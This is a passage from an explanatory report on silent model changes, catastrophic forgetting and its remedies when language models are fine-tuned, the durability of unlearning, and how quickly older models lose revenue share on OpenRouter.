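Some users suspect that a company gives their account a worse model than it gives others. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested this with three accounts of the same tier per provider and found no statistically reliable difference in accuracy between accounts for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A test this small could miss small differences, and it did not compare free accounts with paid ones.

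### Complaints and measurements

Users correctly reported that Claude had deteriorated in 2025 and again in 2026. In the second case, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

The complaints about Codex in autumn 2025 had a less clear basis. Tibo's team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. It did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users also complained of slowness, although response times had improved overall. More sessions were reaching compaction, and people were connecting more tools. Some users could therefore have had worse results because they were using the agent differently, even if it would have done as well as before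 on their old tasks.

All of these findings come from the companies themselves. Outsiders can detect that a service has changed, but it is harder to show that it has become worse. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers replied to their questions but would not give details.

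The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues used a similar method on 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The model's name stayed the same for users, and the replacement may well have been better.

Detecting a decline requires repeatedly giving the same service the same test, which costs much more than checking it with the letter "x". Hourly "x" checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service. The DailyBench project, which ran a broader set of tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

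## Do updates make a model forget what it could do?

Developers often update a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. This can make the model lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of what the model knew, depending on the new data and how the developer runs the training.

### How new training overwrites old skills

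During training, a program computes the loss, a number that rises as the model's outputs get worse. It then works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the new examples

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and no term in the update rule refers to the old task. While the training data includes old examples, a step that harms the old task raises the loss, and later steps correct the harm. Once those examples are gone, the harm no longer raises the loss, so later steps don't correct it.

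Most weights in a neural network serve many skills at once, so changing them to teach one skill can damage others. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that showed this. A small network first learned the 17 addition facts that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. It then trained on the 17 facts that involve a two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% by the tenth, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget a list of word pairs when they learn a second list that conflicts with it, but gradually.

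French points out that shared weights also let a network generalize to new cases. Early researchers reduced forgetting by having each item activate only a few units, but their networks then generalized less well. They also found that interference disappeared if a network had first trained on random samples from a highly regular subject. Modern language models first train on a huge sample of ordinary text, which may be one reason they rarely forget as completely as the 1989 network did.

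### A penalty for moving important weights

The classic remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. A large network can usually solve a task with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good solution to the new task close to the solution for the old one. The method looks for it by adding a penalty to the loss:

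L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ stands for all the weights, θᵢ is one of them, and θ*ᵢ is that weight's value after the network learned the old task, A. L_B is the loss on the new task, B. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on task A rises when the weight changes. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with a stiffer pull on weights that the old task depends on.

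Take an invented network with two weights, both at 0 after task A. The first matters a great deal to task A (F₁ = 8) and the second matters less (F₂ = 1). Task B needs the weights to add up to 2, so its loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)². Ordinary training moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). With λ = 0.25, the penalized loss becomes

(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)² + θ₁² + θ₂²/8

and its lowest point is at θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 1.6. The less important weight now does most of the moving. The table also shows what happens if both springs have the same, average stiffness.

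| Method (invented example) | θ₁ | θ₂ | Loss on task B | Estimated rise in loss on task A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Equal springs | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 2.74 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.04 | 1.44 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every connection in place equally strongly left it too little freedom to learn the later ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest growth in errors. In a second test, an agent learned ten Atari games in turn, with human-level play earning the maximum of 1 point per game. Its total score stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but it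 learned several games with elastic weight consolidation. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on two digit-recognition tests that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning.

The method needs data from the old task to compute F. A developer may have that data, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually doesn't.

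### Counting what a model has forgotten

A model's average score can hide forgetting, because new correct answers cancel out lost ones. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after an update may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. A user who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. It counts the share of questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and the share that go from wrong to right as backward transfer.

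Some of these switches are luck. On questions with k options, they estimate the share of lucky losses as

(share wrong before) / (k − 1) × (share wrong after)

and subtract it. In the example, with four options, this is 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 3%, which leaves 12% as real forgetting. The correction is probably too small. It treats the questions a model can't answer before the update as unrelated to those it can't answer afterwards, when they are likely to be mostly the same ones. If they were exactly the same, the model would be guessing on 40 questions both times. It would guess 10 of them right the first time and then miss three quarters of those, so luck would account for 7.5% instead of 3%.

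Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows some of their totals, corrected for luck.

| Model | Further training | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| s1.1 (32B) | Reasoning, small dataset | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| QwQ (32B) | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4% | 10.3% |
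| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | Large amounts of code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Following instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Code reasoning, large dataset | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics, large dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Average scores can hide forgetting. Qwen2.5-Coder's net loss was only 1.4 points because new correct answers offset most of the ones it lost, which amounted to more than five times that figure. Across the study, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. The worst losses came from heavy training on one narrow subject. INTELLECT-2 forgot almost nothing, probably because its training barely changed it.

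Losses were also uneven across subjects. QwQ gained 22.5% of the mathematics questions and lost 15.7% of those labelled "culture". That label covers only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the loss is weak evidence about culture in general.

*CapTrack* (2026) found that broader training data did not consistently reduce forgetting. It compared models trained on legal text with models trained on a large general collection of instructions. The general data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, but less loss of the ability to handle differently worded prompts.

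### Why some updates do more damage

One cause of forgetting is limited storage capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of 6 million weights that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could not, because it was already close to the limit of what it could store. To keep running costs low, developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, and these may be the hardest to update without losing other abilities. However, the experiments used tiny models, so it is uncertain when a commercial model would reach its limit.

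A low learning rate, which makes each update smaller, also reduces forgetting, but training then takes proportionally more steps to reach the same result on the new task.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the damage to the model's output embeddings. Each token has one, a row of weights that helps determine how likely the model is to produce that token next. At every step, training raises the score of the correct token and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. If an English-speaking model trains only on Korean, most English tokens are never the correct answer, so training keeps lowering their scores.

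Each push is tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, enlarges it. Adam divides each weight's average gradient, m, by its typical size, √v:

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

A very small gradient that always points the same way therefore produces a nearly full-sized step. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and its default value of 10⁻⁸ is too small to slow the changes to these weights much.

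To test this account, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time while training the models on Korean. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51% in five of the six models tested, without harming what the models learned. Freezing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference. The sixth model collapsed at its usual learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

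This suggests that developers could predict damage before an update by counting how much of the old vocabulary the new data lacks. The table shows results for one model, Pythia-410M. The middle column is the share of tokens in the old test text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data.

| New training data | Old text made up of rare tokens | Fall in typical probability of the right next token in old text |
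|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34% | 4% |
| Code | 56% | 8% |
| Korean | 63% | 48% |

The count ranked the three datasets correctly in all three models that Han and colleagues checked, but it can't predict the size of the loss from one model to another.

Their remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output weights alone. An output weight with a typical gradient of 10⁻⁷ then moves about 0.1% of a full step instead of 91%. In seven of eight models, with up to 12 billion weights, this removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting from Korean training. The remedy is less reliable than that range implies, because two of six runs of one model with different random starts recovered little and also learned less Korean. It also helps much less when the new data uses familiar vocabulary, because the forgetting then occurs in the body of the network, where the new learning also takes place.

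### Replaying old material

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that harm to old skills raises the loss again. In Han and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, making 1% of the data old text reduced forgetting by 28%, the change to ε reduced it by 70%, and the two together reduced it by 80%.

The timing of replay seems to make only a modest difference. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. They compared fixed replay with schedules that respond to falling scores, and with their own schedule, which repeats the examples a model is most likely to forget and gradually spaces out the repetitions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.1% without replay, 52.8% with fixed replay and 54.5% with the new schedule. These averages include the competition problems the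 model had just learned. On a test of general knowledge alone, the model scored 59.2% with the new schedule and 57.6% without replay.

People who fine-tune someone else's model seldom have its original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of a model before each update and had it write text resembling its own training data. They then penalized the updated model for changing its predictions on that text. A very small model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a variant of addition, one after another. It kept all four skills with this self-generated replay, but without replay it lost each skill as it learned the next.

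The same approach worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small public model, when it was taught a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another model's training data. Training on the other model's data without comparing predictions to the old ones caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because the unfamiliar text was one more thing to learn. This kind of replay keeps a model close to its own earlier behaviour, whereas training new models on AI-generated text over many generations carries a different risk ("Is it safe to assume that AI capability only grows?").

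### Limiting how far the weights move

Elastic weight consolidation is one of several methods that restrict how an update changes the model. Another popular method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The added weights still change what the model does, so the model can still forget. In Marek and colleagues' test on mathematical text, models trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. In Han and colleagues' Korean test, LoRA reduced forgetting by 12% but also reduced new learning by 27%.

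Another idea is to average the weights from before and after an update. Harmon and colleagues tried this with three models. One improved slightly, and the other two got worse even when the older weights made up only a small part of the mix.

These methods all resist useful changes as well as harmful ones. Elastic weight consolidation and the change to ε have less of this problem because they treat some weights differently from others.

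### Training on the model's own outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Three research groups cited in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, using different settings, and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost unchanged, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning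 got worse at theirs.

Their explanation is that a model's own answers are already fairly likely under its existing weights, so reinforcing them changes its behaviour only a little. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. The larger the divergence on the new task, the more the model had forgotten, whichever training method they used. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. They then built supervised data for the small network that gave perfect answers with the least possible divergence. Training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the harm comes from imitating answers far from what the model would have produced, not from imitation itself.

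Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the gap between the methods comes mostly from their settings. Developers usually choose the settings that score highest on the new task. In one test of tool use, a lower learning rate and fewer examples per step reduced the new-task score by about 1 point but kept scores on older skills 9 points higher. In another, supervised fine-tuning with better settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

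They mainly compare supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a copy of the model that has seen a worked example corrects them. They chose settings for both methods based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine older abilities.

| New task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Supervised: gained / forgotten | Self-distillation: gained / forgotten |
|---|---|---|
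| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 points | 37.0 / 3.2 points |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 points | 28.5 / 2.1 points |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 points | 26.7 / 5.4 points |

The methods perform about equally on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the third. It also tolerates a wider range of learning rates. Learning from a model's own outputs therefore seems to offer a margin of safety, but it isn't necessary for retaining old skills. The dispute isn't fully settled, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found a large gap.

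Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would appear during training, such as how far the weights had moved, and found none, so a developer has to test old skills directly. Testing three of the nine abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) was enough to pick the same settings as testing all nine.

### Erased, or no longer triggered?

A model that gives a wrong answer after an update may still have some of the knowledge. French describes an early test that measures how long a network takes to relearn what it seems to have lost. Networks that failed every old question could often relearn the answers very quickly, so some trace of those answers must have survived. Later work found other cases in which more of the knowledge was lost.

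Language models show many signs of the shallower kind of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, so the answer was hard to extract with the marking software. The measured forgetting shrank when the prompt included examples of the expected format. Joshi and colleagues found that most losses were on tasks that require written output, such as code or a mathematical solution, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. This is consistent with a model that has retained the material but become worse at producing it in the required form.

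Even a loss of this kind can be hard to reverse. Han and colleagues studied the output weights, which govern the words a model produces. Their attempts to undo the drift in these weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. The network's other output weights had adjusted to the drift during training, and those adjustments were no longer useful once the drift was removed.

Whether a lost skill is dormant or gone affects how an operator should respond to a bad update. A clearer prompt or a little extra training may restore a dormant skill. If the skill is gone, the developer has to teach it again or, if someone kept the old weights, return to the previous version. If skills can lie dormant, a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may still have it.

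### Losing safety training

A model also learns to refuse harmful requests in training, and an update can weaken this ability just as it can weaken others. Joshi and colleagues tested nine older abilities, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both belong to the group of writing tasks that accounted for most of the losses, although the new training data was about chemistry, tool use and law.

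Harmon and colleagues' results also vary widely in a category covering safety, ethics and truthfulness, where OpenMath2 lost 19.5% of the questions and INTELLECT-2 lost 0.9%. Many of those questions test what a model knows about moral and legal matters, so they are weaker evidence about how it behaves when someone asks for help with a crime.

A developer therefore can't assume that a harmless update leaves a model's safety behaviour intact, and needs to repeat the safety tests on each new version. If the weights are open, people the developer doesn't know may update the model without ever running those tests.

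### Forgetting on purpose

Unlearning means trying to make a model forget something specific, such as private information or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without losing anything else. It has to be more precise than accidental forgetting and it has to last. A model that fails every question on a dangerous subject may still relearn it quickly, as the early networks French describes did.

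*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) reported that further training could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. This suggests that the methods mostly suppressed the knowledge they were meant to remove and left much of it in the weights. Suppression can still be useful when only the developer holds the weights, because users can't train the model themselves. It offers much less protection once the weights are public.

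The alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden trace of it to revive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering text related to biological threats out of the data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added afterwards, and the filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

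Filtering has to happen before the main training, so it can't remove dangerous information from a model that already exists. A later update on unfiltered data could also put the information back. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt, so a search tool that keeps a model's knowledge current could also give it what its developer left out.

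## How quickly do newer models displace older ones?

A model can lose customers when better models appear, even if its own capabilities have not declined. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, the typical frontier version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. For some uses, however, older models lose hardly any share.

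### A weekly record of model sales

OpenRouter sells software developers access to models from nearly every major AI company through a single connection. Developers can switch models by editing one piece of text in a program, and they pay the model's list price plus a small fee.

The marketplace publishes how many tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues used its data service and 437 archived copies of its rankings to build a weekly record of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion over that period. The researchers estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list prices, then divided that estimate by the total for all paid versions to get its share.

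Sales usually climb in the first few weeks as buyers build a new version into their products, so the measurement starts when a version is four weeks old. A version counts as frontier if, at launch, it is in the top tenth of versions on sale by capability. The median share of the 62 frontier versions fell to half of its starting level after 12 weeks, a quarter after 20 weeks and about 4% after a year. With other cut-offs for frontier or other minimum observation periods, the first halving took 10 to 14 weeks.

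### Measuring decline in log points

A log point is a change of one in the natural logarithm of a quantity. A fall of x log points multiplies the quantity by e⁻ˣ, where e is about 2.718, so a fall of 0.69 halves it and a fall of 3.2 leaves about 4%. Successive changes add up, so two falls of 0.69 make a fall of about 1.39, which leaves a quarter. If a share declines at a steady rate in log points, its half-life (the time it takes to halve) is 0.69 divided by that rate.

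Zhang and colleagues estimate the decline at 3.2 log points a year, with a range of 2.4 to 3.6 depending on the method. The lowest estimate includes only versions still on sale after a year, so it leaves out those that failed sooner. By comparison, packaged software depreciates at 0.8 log points a year in the US national accounts, and large cloud companies depreciate their servers at about 0.3.

### Why a fixed model loses share

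The explanation starts with how buyers choose. Suppose they prefer more capable models but also have tastes and needs of their own that nobody can predict. A standard model of such choices, called a logit, gives version i the share

sᵢ = e^(θkᵢ) / D

Here kᵢ is the version's capability, and D is the sum of e^(θk) over everything on sale, including version i. θ measures how strongly demand responds to capability. The full model also includes price, held constant here because developers rarely change it.

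Capability is measured using test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on many models. It is expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely the models' capabilities spread around their average. Zhang and colleagues estimated θ at 2.74 by comparing the shares of more and less capable versions. A version one standard deviation more capable than another would then have e^2.74, or about 15, times its share, other things being equal.

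Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln sᵢ = θkᵢ − ln D

The version's weights are fixed, so kᵢ never changes and the share can move only through D. Now suppose that the alternatives improve by g standard deviations a year, as developers replace their versions with better ones. Each alternative's term in D then grows at the rate θg. The version's own term makes up a fraction sᵢ of D and doesn't grow, so D as a whole grows at θg(1 − sᵢ). The version's share falls at that rate:

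rate of decline = θ × (1 − sᵢ) × g

If a version has a 5% share and its rivals improve by an illustrative 1.2 standard deviations a year, its share falls at a rate of 2.74 × 0.95 × 1.2 = 3.1 log points a year. The half-life is 0.69 / 3.1 = 0.22 years, or nearly twelve weeks. After a year, about 4% of the original share is left, which is 0.2% of the market.

The formula also works for a developer that stops releasing new versions. The table compares this case with two cases of a single version. The last column allows for the decline speeding up slightly as the share shrinks.

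| What stops improving | Starting share | Rivals' growth per year | Initial decline, log points a year | Share left after a year, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version, illustrative growth | 5% | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4% |
| One version, measured growth | 1.6% | 1.03 | 2.8 | 6% |
| A large developer, measured growth | 27% | 1.03 | 2.1 | 8% |

The second row uses the measured growth of the frontier and the average share of a frontier version in its first year. The formula gives 2.8, which is close to the 2.56 log points of share that such a version lost to other products in that year, according to a separate calculation. That calculation uses neither θ nor the growth rate.

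### Uses in which old models last

Buyers care more about capability in some kinds of work than in others, so the formula predicts different rates of decline. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and Zhang and colleagues measured each frontier version's share of tokens in each use.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life of a frontier version's share | Measured rate divided by predicted rate |
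|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 1.38 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 1.17 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.20 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 0.62 |
| Legal | 1% | 22 weeks | 1.15 |
| Health | 1% | 38 weeks | 0.57 |
| Translation | 1% | No decline | 0 |

The result for the whole marketplace mostly reflects programming, which accounts for half the tokens. Customers who use a model for role-play keep it much longer. In translation, frontier versions are still gaining users months after launch, and their average share rises from 1.6% in the second month to 3.0% around the end of the first year. Versions more than a year old handle 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens.

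Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the models that people chose for different uses in late 2025. The chosen models' average score on an index of benchmarks was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A likely reason is that older or weaker models already translate well enough, so buyers have little reason to pay for a better one or to test it.

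In translation, a version's share does decline when measured from its peak instead of from four weeks after launch, at about a third of the predicted rate. Measuring from the peak exaggerates declines, however, because some peaks are due to chance.

On average, the predictions fit the twelve uses well. The best-fitting line through the results has a slope of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.10. But this fit depends on measuring capability-sensitivity with data from before May 2025. Over the full period, the estimate for programming is 1.9 instead of 3.0, which would predict a little under half of the decline that occurred. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to later data that lists only the fifty largest models in each use, and partly to a real fall in sensitivity. The formula is a good guide to why shares fall and roughly how fast,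 but it is too uncertain to forecast what will happen to a particular version.

### Rivals and successors

A version can lose its place to another company's model or to its own developer's next one.

Zhang and colleagues divided up the losses using a reference group of versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices. They assumed the appeal of these versions stays constant, so any fall in the group's combined share must come from improvement elsewhere. They attributed each frontier version's loss to the products that gained. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer rivals accounted for 84% of the average loss and the developer's own successors for 14%. Price changes to older versions accounted for almost none of it.

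The split depends on the assumptions. If buyers see one company's versions as closer substitutes for each other than for rivals' versions, successors account for about a third of the loss and rivals still account for about four fifths. The total can exceed 100% because the old version also gains some appeal in this calculation, which offsets part of the loss. Rivals' share of the loss falls to 68% with a different definition of a frontier version, and to 53% if the reference group includes only versions at least a year old. Rivals remain the larger cause in all of these cases.

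The data clearly show that older versions lose share steadily, but nobody can reliably attribute a particular month's loss to a particular release. Rivals release comparable models more than once every two weeks, so an old version rarely goes a month without new competition. An existing version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the few four-week periods without one.

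### The fall of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The most dramatic case on the OpenRouter marketplace was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned more than 80% of all paid revenue there in early 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, and within four weeks the older version had lost three quarters of its share, although its price and weights had not changed.

Most users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem to have switched from an older Claude model rather than from a competitor's. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) saw no obvious change in daily use of leading models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta around the release. In a later study that replaces this preliminary one, Demirer and colleagues found that the older Claude lost nearly one token for every token the new one gained. The same thing happened when Claude 4 Sonnet came out, although many people kept using 3.7.

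OpenAI's GPT-4o had a more typical decline. Its share of revenue reached 18%, then fell in steps as rivals released new models. A year after launch, its share was below 1%.

A new model can also attract work that existing models weren't doing. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, quickly became popular in February 2025. Fradkin and Demirer et al. saw no matching drop in the use of its competitors, and both concluded that the model had probably expanded the market.

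These release studies seem to conflict with the finding that rivals take most of the lost share. One reason is that the release studies follow a few popular models for weeks, while the four-fifths figure covers a typical frontier version over a year. They also measure different things. Suppose an old version handles 20 of a market's 100 units of work, and a new rival brings in another 100 units from new customers. The old version still handles 20 units, but its share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues' calculation would attribute that loss to the rival, even though no customer had left. Their result therefore doesn't mean that four out of five departing customers went to another company.

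Newer models do replace older ones within applications that continue to run. In a sample of 277 applications, Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of the work inside each application fell by 0.056 log points a week, compared with 0.074 for the same versions across the marketplace. Customers abandoning old applications would not explain the decline within each application. The typical new frontier version joined an application's ten most-used models about a week after launch.

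### Developers keep their place longer than their versions do

Anthropic earned the most revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. It kept its lead by releasing new versions as older ones declined. It typically released a frontier model one week after a rival did.

The lead changed more often when measured by volume of text. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each processed the most tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of the marketplace's tokens, and none had existed in February. A developer with cheap models can process the most tokens without earning the most revenue.

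Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a developer's technical lead lasts. After a release put a developer well ahead of the average for the five leading developers, the gap closed at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so it halved in 12 to 17 months. This estimate is rough, and one version of the calculation gives a 90% interval of 0.17 to 1.42. Even at the top of that range, a developer's lead shrinks much more slowly than a single version's share, which falls at 3.2 log points a year, because a developer can carry its data, methods and earlier models into its next release.

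### A smaller share of a larger market

As the first section mentioned, the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less, because paid revenue on OpenRouter had grown roughly twelvefold. The median fall is 39% if a frontier version is defined as one in the top tenth of models launched the same week. Both figures exclude versions that disappeared within the year ("How long do models stay in service, and what happens when they are retired?"). They also cover only sales through OpenRouter, so they exclude copies of open-weight models that people run for themselves ("What outlasts a model's retirement?").

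Stable revenue doesn't guarantee that a model is handling as many requests as before. Coding agents on the marketplace used an average of 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. If token use per request rose similarly for an old version, it could bring in the same revenue from far fewer requests.

Steady revenue also depends on continued growth of the market:

growth in a version's revenue = growth of the market − decline of its share

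with all three in log points. A version losing 3.2 log points of share a year keeps its revenue only if the market grows about 25-fold. In a market that merely doubled each year, its revenue would fall by about 92%. An old model could therefore lose most of its absolute influence soon after overall growth slowed, even if the pace of new releases stayed the same.

### Could an old model survive by cutting its price?

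Developers seldom cut prices to keep older models competitive. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they recorded for individual versions, and prices of heavily used versions rose as often as they fell. The price of a given level of capability still dropped by about 71% a year because new versions offered more for the money.

How much a price cut would help depends on λ, the price-sensitivity of demand, which can't be estimated precisely from the data. Measuring it well requires price changes that are unrelated to a model's quality. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the arrival of DeepSeek's very cheap models in January 2025, but other companies' list prices barely changed. The same calculation gave similar answers in all 26 eight-week periods they checked, so it had not isolated the effect of DeepSeek's arrival. Their main estimate, 0.69, mostly reflects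 expensive models selling less than cheaper ones with similar test scores. If the expensive models have advantages that the tests don't measure, the true sensitivity is higher. Other methods gave values from 0.87 to about 2.

The price cut a version would need to hold its share depends heavily on λ, which is uncertain. In the worked example, the price would have to fall by θg/λ log points a year, which is a 99% cut if λ is 0.69 and an 81% cut if λ is 2. Either would be drastic, but an 81% cut is close to the rate at which capability was already becoming cheaper.

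To avoid hidden differences in quality between models, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that charged 1% more sold about 1.1% fewer tokens. This measures how readily buyers change hosts, but they may be less willing to change models.

The weak price estimates don't undermine the main finding, because the fall in share is measured directly from sales. They do affect θ somewhat, because estimating it requires separating the appeal of capability from the appeal of a low price. Most of the alternative methods give a θ between 2.5 and 3.3. In the worked example, the predicted half-life would be about 13 weeks at the lower value and 10 weeks at the higher one.

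### Users who stay

Some people keep using a model long after better ones arrive. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined records of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. They grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later were much less likely to stay.

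One explanation for why some users stay with an older model is the "Glass Slipper" effect, named after Cinderella. A new model is sometimes the first that can do a particular job. People who need that job done build their systems around it, and switching later would take time and risk new errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal group, on this account because neither had seemed like a breakthrough.

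The explanation is plausible but untested. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't see what users wrote, so they couldn't check whether the loyal users had a task that earlier models failed at. People who try a model in its first month may also be more committed users in general. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they present such loyal groups as a signal investors should look for.

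The retention measure also counts anyone who returns, however little they use the model. A customer who has moved nearly all their work to a newer model counts as retained, so a model can keep 40% of its users while its market share collapses. Some users return after leaving. In one group that had started with DeepSeek R1, the number of active users rose again around the third month, perhaps because they had tried other models and preferred R1.

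When a product uses several models at once, a newer model often displaces an older one only partly, and the older one can keep a smaller role for some time. In April 2025, Fradkin found that two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, were each still sending substantial work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become their most-used model.

### Buyers missing from the marketplace

OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most AI customers. They are mainly software developers who chose a service designed for switching, and coding agents account for much of the traffic. That traffic doesn't include large companies' use under negotiated contracts or people's use of a developer's own products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as rates for revenue that competitors can realistically win.

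They expect the missing groups to switch models at different speeds. Old versions probably lose traffic at least as quickly in a developer's own app, because most users move at once when the developer changes the default model. Large companies probably move more slowly, because they have to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software to it.

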